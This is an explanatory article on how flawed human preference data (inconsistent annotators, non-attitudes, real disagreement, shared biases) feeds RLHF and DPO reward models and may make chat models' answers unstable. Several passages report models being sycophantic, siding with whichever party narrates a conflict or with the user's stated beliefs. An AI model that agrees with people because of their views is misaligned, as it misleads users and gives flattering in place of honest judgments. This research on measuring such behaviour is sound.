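# Inconsistency and bias in human preference data, and the stability of aligned language models

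## How human comparisons shape a language model, and what a stable answer is

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developers then train it to act as an assistant, partly by using human judgments. People called annotators read two or more answers to the same request and record which is better. The choices and scores they record are called preference data. Annotators contradict themselves and one another, and many of them share tastes that have little to do with quality, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that agree with them. Chat models also sometimes answer differently when only the wording of a question changes. Researchers disagree about how much of that instability comes from the flaws in the data.

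Changing one verb in a question can reverse the position that a model's answer implies. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten recent models a set of moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and redistribution, and ended each with a yes/no question. Two versions of the prompt were identical except that one used "approve" and the other "oppose". A person who approves of a course of action should say yes to the first and no to the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, usually said no to both when Huang ran it without its reasoning mode. Many of its replies were not a plain yes or no, and only 43% of the planned sets of four prompts gave complete results, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The model did not simply lack a view, since its ratings of the same courses of action on numerical scales agreed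 fairly well across wordings. Some newer models did better on the yes/no questions, including Claude Opus 5, which showed only small effects at its highest reasoning setting.

### From predicting text to answering questions

The usual training recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe each step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

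OpenAI began with GPT-3, a base model, which is a language model trained to predict the next piece of text from a very large sample of writing but not trained as an assistant. Base models are poor at conversation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, had to filter out replies in which base models went on to generate further questions. To turn GPT-3 into an assistant, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

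Annotators then ranked between four and nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Some interfaces also let annotators record how much better one answer is, on five- or eight-point scales, but developers commonly reduce this to which answer was preferred before training on it.

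A reward model turns these records into numbers. It is a language model with its last layer removed, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score instead of more text. The link between scores and choices is a statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) traces to a paper by Bradley and Terry from 1952. It holds that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

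P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Turned round, the formula gives the gap between the scores as the logarithm of the odds:

s(A) − s(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the gap between the scores of A and B is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2. Gaps add up, so if 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gap between A and C is about 1.69. The formula therefore predicts that about 84.5% prefer A to C, even if the actual share is different. It cannot represent circular preferences, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

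Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. A perfect fit was unlikely, because the InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The reward models' scores predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a second annotator's choice does. Ouyang and colleagues found that the predictions were correct 72.4% of the time for annotators who had supplied the training data and 69.6% of the time for annotators new to the model.

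In the last step the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant towards answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. What it maximises is not the score alone but this, averaged over prompts and answers:

score − β × drift

Drift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the model that had only been trained to imitate example answers. Training penalizes drift because the reward model is an approximation, and a model optimized hard enough against it will produce answers that score well for reasons other than quality. Without the penalty, according to *Back to Basics* (2024), the model's text loses coherence.

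The number β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how hard tuning pushes towards high scores and away from the starting behaviour. In the ideal solution, the assistant's odds of giving answer A over answer B equal its starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). For the 70% majority, with its gap of 0.85, the odds rise by a factor of 2.3 at β = 1 and about 4,800 at β = 0.1, which turns a modest majority among annotators into near-certainty in the assistant. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal solution, but they shift the odds in the same direction.

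Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, pursues the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that, in the ideal solution to that objective, an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability of that answer to the starting model's, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO substitutes this expression for the score in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as much easier to implement and tune, and as a standard alternative for models with public weights. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so flaws in the comparisons are as much a problem for it as for RLHF.

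Alignment training combines imitation of example answers with tuning on preference data. Developers now often add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. They also replace some human comparisons with judgments from other AI models, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between the two in the latest systems. As of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. That makes it hard to trace an unstable answer in a commercial model to particular annotators' choices.

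### What counts as a stable answer

A model is stable if it gives the same answer to questions that differ only in ways that should not matter. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

Paraphrasing a question is the most familiar way to test whether a model's answer is stable. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared answers to questions such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" They built a set of about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and also compared multiple-choice with open-ended versions and translations into four languages. They measured how much the probabilities a model gave to supporting and opposing a position changed between versions, from zero for identical answers to about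 0.46 for a complete reversal. The large models were reasonably consistent, and at least as consistent as the human participants. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral answers shifted when they only relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

A model that says no to every question would get a perfect score on a paraphrase test, but logically paired questions would expose it. In Huang's pairs, yes to "approve" and no to "oppose" both favour the course of action, so a coherent model should give them the same probability. If p is the probability of yes to "approve" and q is the probability of no to "oppose", Huang takes p + q − 1 as the model's stance and p − q as the effect of the answer format. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, p − q was −0.91, where the minimum is −1, so the model must have said no to each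 version at least 91% of the time.

Other studies have also found a lean towards "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested for a tendency to agree and found a tendency to answer "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports an experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder with everyday conflicts, in which people had to judge either doing something or not doing it. Human answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between "yes" and "no". The difference for the four models, all now old, ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

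Pairs can also consist of two sides of a quarrel. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and gave each model both the original post and a version from the other party's side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, and the parent describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. If a model's answers clear the narrator in both versions, they contradict each other. This happened with DeepSeek's model in 82.3% of pairs through the company's developer interface and in 43% through its public chat site. A fair stability test therefore has to use the same access route throughout, because systems with the same model name can behave quite differently.

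Other tests measure sycophancy, which is agreeing with a view because the user holds it, by asking the same question with different user opinions attached. In one benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, a user gives a short biography and some beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A stable model would give the same answer to a user with opposite beliefs. Cues other than opinions can also matter, since real users convey confidence, distress or a wish for reassurance. *SyPS* (2026) argues that tests with a single neutral prompt may therefore understate the problem.

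Questions with similar wording can differ in meaning, so the answer may, and sometimes should, change. Moore and colleagues give the example of someone who opposes euthanasia morally but would not ban it. They checked 657 of their paraphrases on controversial topics by hand and rejected three, including a pair in which one question was about whether the government has a "responsibility" to offer undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship and the other about whether it "should" provide one. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models about the same moral scenario under different framings and translated the replies into formal logic. The share of pairs with contradictions ranged from near zero to 78%. The framings deliberately brought out slightly different moral tensions, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable.

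Another test repeats the same prompt several times. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to over half the items in a task of matching emojis to tweets, across five runs each at a setting that allows little randomness. Both were highly consistent on mathematics. Repeats are the baseline for every other test, because a difference between answers to two paraphrases means little if answers to the same prompt vary as much. Huang checked this for the numerical ratings and found that, in the median model configuration, repeat noise made up only about 10% of the variation between forms of a question, and the rest depended on the form.

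So not every changed answer is a fault. A model should drop a wrong answer when a user corrects it. Several emojis may suit a tweet equally well, and a developer who wants a model to imitate a varied population needs its answers to vary. Close calls are harder to judge. Huang found that the answer format had the strongest effect on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and no effect where it clearly favored one answer. A random choice between nearly equal options does little harm, but the choice isn't random if the verb in the question always determines it.

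### Three kinds of flaw in preference data

The 70% preference for A over B could arise in at least three ways. Every annotator may think A is slightly better but pick B three times in ten because they hesitate, tire or misclick. Alternatively, 70% of annotators may firmly prefer A while the other 30% just as firmly prefer B. Or the two answers may be equally good, but A is longer and most annotators favour longer answers. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85 in all three cases.

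These are different problems. The hesitant annotators show random inconsistency. If asked again, some would switch, in no particular direction, so more data should in principle help. The divided annotators show real disagreement. They would make the same choices if asked again, so more data would only measure the split more exactly. This disagreement is a flaw in the data only because one score cannot record it. The lean towards length is a systematic bias that many annotators share, and collecting more of the same comparisons reinforces it in a reward model. Besides length and sycophancy, Lambert lists formatting habits and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words.

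Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard practice treats all disagreement as random noise that aggregation can remove. They accept that this is roughly right where one answer is clearly better. It fails for questions of value and where annotators interpret the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own interpretation consistently. Asking the same person twice would not reveal this difference, so a dataset can pass a simple repeat check and still combine judgments of different qualities.

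There are four explanations for the instability of finished models, and the first three trace it to such flaws. The first is that annotators often had no real preference and made up an answer on the spot, so the model learned from whatever details of wording or layout swayed them. The second is that the preferences are real but conflict, and combining them into a single score produces a position few people hold. The third is that annotators share certain tastes, which tuning for a high score exaggerates until a cue such as the user's opinion can outweigh the substance of the question. The fourth is that most of the instability comes from outside the preference data, from what the base model learned from its training text and from the format of the question.

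## The view that many recorded preferences are not preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in many cases annotators have no preference between two answers, not even a hesitant one that would show if the question were repeated often enough. RLHF assumes that each annotator prefers one of the answers, that the task captures this preference, and that combining many people's choices brings out the truth when they disagree. Most critics of preference data have questioned the last assumption, because people have different values, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. If an annotator had no view, it makes little sense to ask how much weight that view deserves, or to build a reward model tailored to that annotator.

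If many recorded preferences are not real preferences, that would be a simple explanation for unstable chat models. The reward model cannot tell apart the choices annotators considered and those they made without having a view. If an alarming-sounding technical term swayed the annotators, the reward model may learn to score that term as if people cared about it. A rewording that adds or removes the term could then change the assistant's answer.

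### Survey answers without opinions

The idea comes from research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people and many issues, the correlation was close to zero. Converse called these answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and later researchers found that offering a "don't know" option sharply shifts survey results. Well-informed people also give non-attitudes on questions they have never considered. Annotators face many such questions. For example, few people have a settled view on how a chatbot should return a greeting.

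Psychologists found a different kind of instability in people who did seem to have preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people decide differently when the same facts are worded differently, which is known as framing. For example, "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of retrieving one they already hold. The political scientist John Zaller suggested that this might happen because people hold many considerations, some of them conflicting, and answer from the few that come to mind. Their answers are sincere, but might differ on another day if other considerations came to mind first.

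*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported a conflict between choosing and scoring similar to the one Lichtenstein and Slovic found. The study used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Some annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The scores and choices conflicted in 59.4% of pairs.

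The answer with the higher score lost the direct comparison in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which happens easily on a seven-point scale. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed on it about two times in three. Still, the methods matched in just 40.6% of pairs overall, and they would have matched in about 33% if the scores and choices had been unrelated.

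One group of 13 annotators did the scoring and a different 13 did the choosing, so the study doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves. Part of the conflict must be ordinary disagreement between people. Another part probably comes from the methods themselves, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a similar conflict rate, 58%, when it judged about 42,000 pairs both ways. In one example, the annotators who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for its density and for straying from the instructions.

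Whether people compared or scored answers also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the selected answers directly with those of an older OpenAI model, the choice-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points with the choice-trained model and 5 with the score-trained one.

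### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types, and propose to tell them apart mainly by asking the same thing more than once.

A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference. Researchers can test for non-attitudes by showing the same item again later, when the second response should bear little relation to the first. An annotator who guesses between two answers will match their earlier choice about half the time.

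A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever features stand out. The test for it is to change the wording while keeping the meaning. If the score moves a lot, much of the judgment probably came from the wording.

A measurement artifact arises when the rating task fails, for instance because an annotator misunderstands the scale or does not read the answer. High marks for an obviously bad answer are a sign of this. Ghafouri and colleagues also include cases where annotators understand a word such as "helpful" differently. Repeating or rewording the question will not expose these differences, so researchers would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups use the same criterion.

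A genuine preference should persist when a question is repeated or reworded, fit the annotator's related views, and predict what they choose in practice. It need not be perfectly stable, and Ghafouri and colleagues allow for real attitudes that have not yet settled.

Because a single response could belong to any of the four types, the tests need data with repeats. Preference datasets rarely include repeats on purpose, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for accidental ones.

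### Conflicting scores in two datasets

The first dataset comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show them the number. The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness, from 0 to 100.

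Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats, pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They identified these pairs using embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They counted a pair as a conflict when its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM they found 136 conflicts among 683 pairs (19.9%), with an average gap of 34 points. In PluriHarms they found 240 among 673 (35.7%).

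The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and a team member who examined the pairs found that only three made the same request in different words. The other four differed in ways that ought to affect the score. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps, including names. An annotator who finds the second more harmful is doing the job properly. The published breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 conflicts were of this kind, with annotators giving the higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues also considered worse.

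Embeddings are good at finding texts on the same subject but can miss a difference in what the texts ask for. This is a particular problem with Li and colleagues' dataset. They had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from completely harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two versions of the same prompt into the final set, so two very similar prompts may differ in harm by design. The PRISM percentage also depends heavily on which pairs are eligible. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, the conflict rate was 54.9%.

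The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms are better evidence. Of 281 observations, 70.8% had scores within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% had scores more than 30 points apart. The largest gap was on two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one annotator scored 100 and 0. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24.2% of observations for the reactor pair, 22.2% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 5% for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

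Even these pairs may not be fully equivalent. One of the software prompts includes the condition "without exploiting them", while the other omits it and asks for "detailed steps". A cautious annotator could reasonably see a difference, but hardly one as large as the 81 points that one annotator recorded. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with two reworded pairs. Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed their answers by 15 points or more.

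### One greeting, three scores

PRISM also contains exact repeats. Of the 136 conflicts, 65 involved identical prompts and answers, and in 44 of those the answer also came from the same model. The scores in these 44 cases differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they could think of no preference that would explain such scores. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same reply, in which a model declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 91 for a reply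 that only repeated the user's message. The last case, in which a model agreed with a political statement, reflected a genuine but unsettled preference.

This sorting relied on judgment more than on the tests. All 44 cases had already failed the repeat test, which is supposed to identify non-attitudes, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to separate the types by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They report that every conflict over greetings and other small talk was a non-attitude and take this as support for the scheme, but content was one of the criteria they had used to classify the cases. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a missing preference and a very unstable one can look the same to an observer.

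The 44 cases also cannot show how common the problem is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases with large gaps between scores and left out the repeats where the scores agreed. Eighteen of the cases were small talk, and only four concerned ethical or political questions, where the argument matters most.

The layout of PRISM may account for some of the gaps. In the first turn of a conversation, participants scored up to four models' answers side by side, so a plain greeting's score might depend on whether the answers beside it were livelier or broken. In later turns they scored two answers from a single model together, and some apparent repeats could be identical answers on the same screen. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that a slider adds noise to each person's scores. Converting the scores into choices before training, as developers commonly do, would remove much of this noise,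 because someone who scores every answer 40 points lower on a bad day still puts them in the same order.

### Do unsteady annotators tilt the results?

If unsteady annotators scored too high as often as too low, a developer could ignore them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in PluriHarms they lean one way. To measure steadiness they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

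inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / expected variance for the same number of that annotator's scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores for prompts on one theme are as scattered as their scores for unrelated prompts. Most annotators' average ratios were below 1. The half with lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, and that averaging everyone's scores therefore makes the data more lenient.

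The ratio may also reflect whether annotators judge a prompt by its subject or by its specific request. Suppose two annotators score five prompts about privacy that range from harmless to dangerous. One gives all five an 80 because privacy is a serious matter. The other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the first has the lower ratio and counts as steadier, although the second may have read the prompts more carefully. The first also has the higher average. Because Li and colleagues deliberately varied the harm, the 13-point difference could partly be a difference between people who judge by subject and people who judge by request. It is unclear how much of it, if any, comes from unstable preferences.

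In simulations by Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the less steady annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 11.3% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators, took the majority verdict with 50 as the dividing line, and compared draws from everyone with draws from the steadier or the less steady half. Their appendix counts 17 flipped prompts out of 150 when only the steadier half voted, and another 11 when only the less steady half voted. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% seems to add these two counts together (28 of 150), so 11.3% is the better estimate of what filtering does.

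Li and colleagues also aimed for 64% of the prompts in their dataset to be borderline requests, in the middle of the harm range. Verdicts on such requests flip easily, and two random panels of five would disagree about some of them too. The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of requests.

### Inattention and weak preferences

Boredom is an obvious alternative explanation. PRISM's task took 70 minutes on average, and the PluriHarms annotators had 150 prompts to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the PluriHarms annotators they analysed had passed attention checks and judged the clear-cut cases sensibly, and that the conflicts depended on the content. Age, education, politics and other traits also barely predicted who was inconsistent, which counts against there being a few identifiable bad annotators.

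The Goldman Sachs questions support part of this reply. Slips of the slider should be about as likely on these questions as on others, but large gaps occurred in only 5% of cases, against more than 22% for the two technical pairs. Careless reading is harder to rule out, because technical prompts take more effort to read. The argument from content is even weaker in PRISM, because a bored annotator would be especially likely to stop paying attention when scoring a reply to "Hello". Inattention would therefore explain erratic scores for greetings as well as non-attitudes would.

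An experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, gives the theory more direct support. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and explain each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

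People who can defend either answer probably don't hold their choices very firmly. But the page never showed the two answers together, and participants may have trusted the website over their own memory. Some participants who reported nothing wrong still gave explanations that fitted their original choice. Missing a swap is also different from choosing differently the next time, which only a retest can measure.

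*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested people's preferences between answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair used information about the participant. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", although with so few comparisons that difference could be chance.

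If ties are ignored, a match rate of 68% fits two very different accounts. In the first, a share f of the choices are coin flips and the rest never change. Coin flips match half the time, so the match rate is 1 − f/2, and 68% would mean that 64% of the choices were coin flips. In the second, everyone has a mild preference and picks the answer they favour with probability p each time. The match rate is then p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. The Bradley–Terry model describes this kind of hesitation quite well. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to repeat each comparison several times and see whether some are always stable and others completely random.

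Annotators can be much more consistent when the task is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), they rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. In 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and the average change was a third of a point or less. The sample is small and the ratings measure similarity rather than preference, but the result suggests that consistency depends a good deal on the task, and not only on the annotators.

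### What unstable data would do to a model

Ghafouri and colleagues studied unstable data but trained no model, so their evidence does not show that an assistant trained on such data gives unstable answers. They also accept that RLHF works well in practice, which is hard to explain if much of its data does not record real preferences. They suggest that the flaws may be harmless in everyday use, that models may learn robust patterns despite them, or that tests of the finished models may rely on human judgments with the same flaws.

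Non-attitudes alone would poorly explain why answers change with wording. If 90% of annotators with a view prefer answer A, and half of the recorded choices are coin flips, the data will show a 70% preference for A. The gap between the two answers' reward scores falls from about 2.2 to 0.85, but A still scores higher. The reward model learns a weaker version of the correct preference, and the coin flips don't teach it to respond to any particular word.

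Constructed preferences could teach a model to judge the same content differently depending on its wording, but only if the wording sways many annotators in the same direction. This did not happen with one pair of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms, which concerned software. More than a fifth of the annotators changed their scores by over 30 points, but they moved in both directions, so the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. It may have happened with another pair, about a reactor, where the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. A model trained on scores like those could learn that one way of describing the same sabotage is less harmful than the other. However, that is a single pair of prompts, and the annotators were judging requests, whereas the preference data behind a chat model consists of judgments about answers.

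## The view that people really disagree and one score cannot represent them

Annotators can also disagree because they want different things from an assistant, even when each is sure of what they want. On this view, the fault lies in combining their judgments into one score. Tuning towards that score may favour whichever group supplied more of the comparisons. It may also make the assistant's answers fragile, because competing answers score close together where people are split, and a small detail of the prompt could decide which one the assistant gives.

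### A cycle among consistent annotators

Three annotators rank answers A, B and C to the same prompt. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns each two-thirds majority into a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. If A scores 0.69 above B, and B scores 0.69 above C, then A must score about 1.39 above C. But the annotators' choices require C to score 0.69 above A, so no set of scores fits all three majorities. Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, or half overall, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one on each.

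A different scoring formula would not help when majority preferences form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, required only that the answer a majority prefers gets the higher score, by any amount. They proved that, leaving exact ties aside, such scores exist only if there is no cycle. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of the ways to divide annotators among those rankings produce a cycle. If three or more annotators each rank the answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This also holds if some answers are more popular than others, provided the differences in popularity stay within fixed bounds.

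These theorems probably overstate the practical problem. Real annotators don't rank at random, and most will put a wrong or garbled answer last. A single cycle in a long list of answers also satisfies the theorem, even if it involves only mediocre ones. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, in which three form a cycle but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A reward model could still give that fourth answer the highest score.

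### Why near-ties might make answers unstable

RLHF ideally multiplies the assistant's odds of giving answer A over B by exp(gap/β), so a small change in the scores could matter. Suppose the starting odds are even, β is 0.1, and rewording a prompt lowers the gap by 0.2 because the reward model reacts slightly to some incidental feature of the wording. If the gap falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the assistant gives answer A more than 99.9% of the time under both wordings. If it falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the chance of answer A drops from 73% to 27%.

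This step is an inference from the formula, and the evidence for it so far is indirect. A direct test would train a model on the judgments of known annotators and check whether its answers change most on the questions the annotators disagreed on. Huang's finding that the answer format matters most when a model is nearly undecided fits the argument. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which reports tests on 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit, also fits in part. The models' verdicts flipped mostly in morally ambiguous cases, and how consistently a model judged repeats of the same conflict predicted how easily an edit would flip its verdict, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71.

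Other results from the same tests fit this view less well. Surface edits to the text flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is hardly more than chance, since models changed their own verdicts on 4% to 13% of plain repeats. Retelling the conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%. In more than a third of the conflicts, the verdict held under the surface edits but flipped with the point of view, so these were not close calls that any small detail could change. A model may also be undecided for reasons unrelated to annotators, such as disagreement among the people who wrote its training text.

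### How pooled comparisons choose a winner

When people disagree without forming a cycle, a reward model can rank the answers, but the answer it ranks first may not be the majority's choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. It proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often.

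For example, suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted model scores B about 0.3 above A, so it predicts that roughly 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

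Small changes in who compares which answers can reverse this result. If the larger group grows from 60% to 70%, A wins with an average of 70% against B's 65%. If nobody writes answer C, A wins even with the original group sizes. If members of the larger group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known for rewarding this kind of misreporting.

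The example suggests another way disagreement could make a model unstable. Annotators compare the answers a model wrote, and two wordings of one question may produce different sets of answers. If C appears in only one set, the reward model might learn to favour B for one wording and A for the other. This is also an inference, and a reward model that generalises well across similar prompts would reduce the difference.

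Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of the students who give feedback come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly improves the answers for most students but badly harms the few who need the money. No method can reliably work out the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons can still rank answers correctly by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, as it would if annotators were merely hesitant.

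A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can do worse on each criterion than a model trained on that criterion alone. Anthropic collected about half of its HH-RLHF comparisons by asking which answer was more helpful and the other half by asking which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the pooled model 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model picked the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time, slightly less often than the helpfulness model, which did so 72.6% of the time.

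### What annotators disagree about

Disagreement matters most for this view if it has a pattern. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000), two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. Not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

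Three of the researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. These figures indicate that individuals often differ about how much detail they want, even though people favour longer answers on average. However, the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and agreed with each other only moderately.

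Standard reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators are split as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores from the annotators' combined judgments. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. This is evidence against the near-tie argument, which assumes that divided opinions produce similar scores. If a reward model strongly favors one side's answer, an assistant trained on it could be quite stable but fail to represent the other side.

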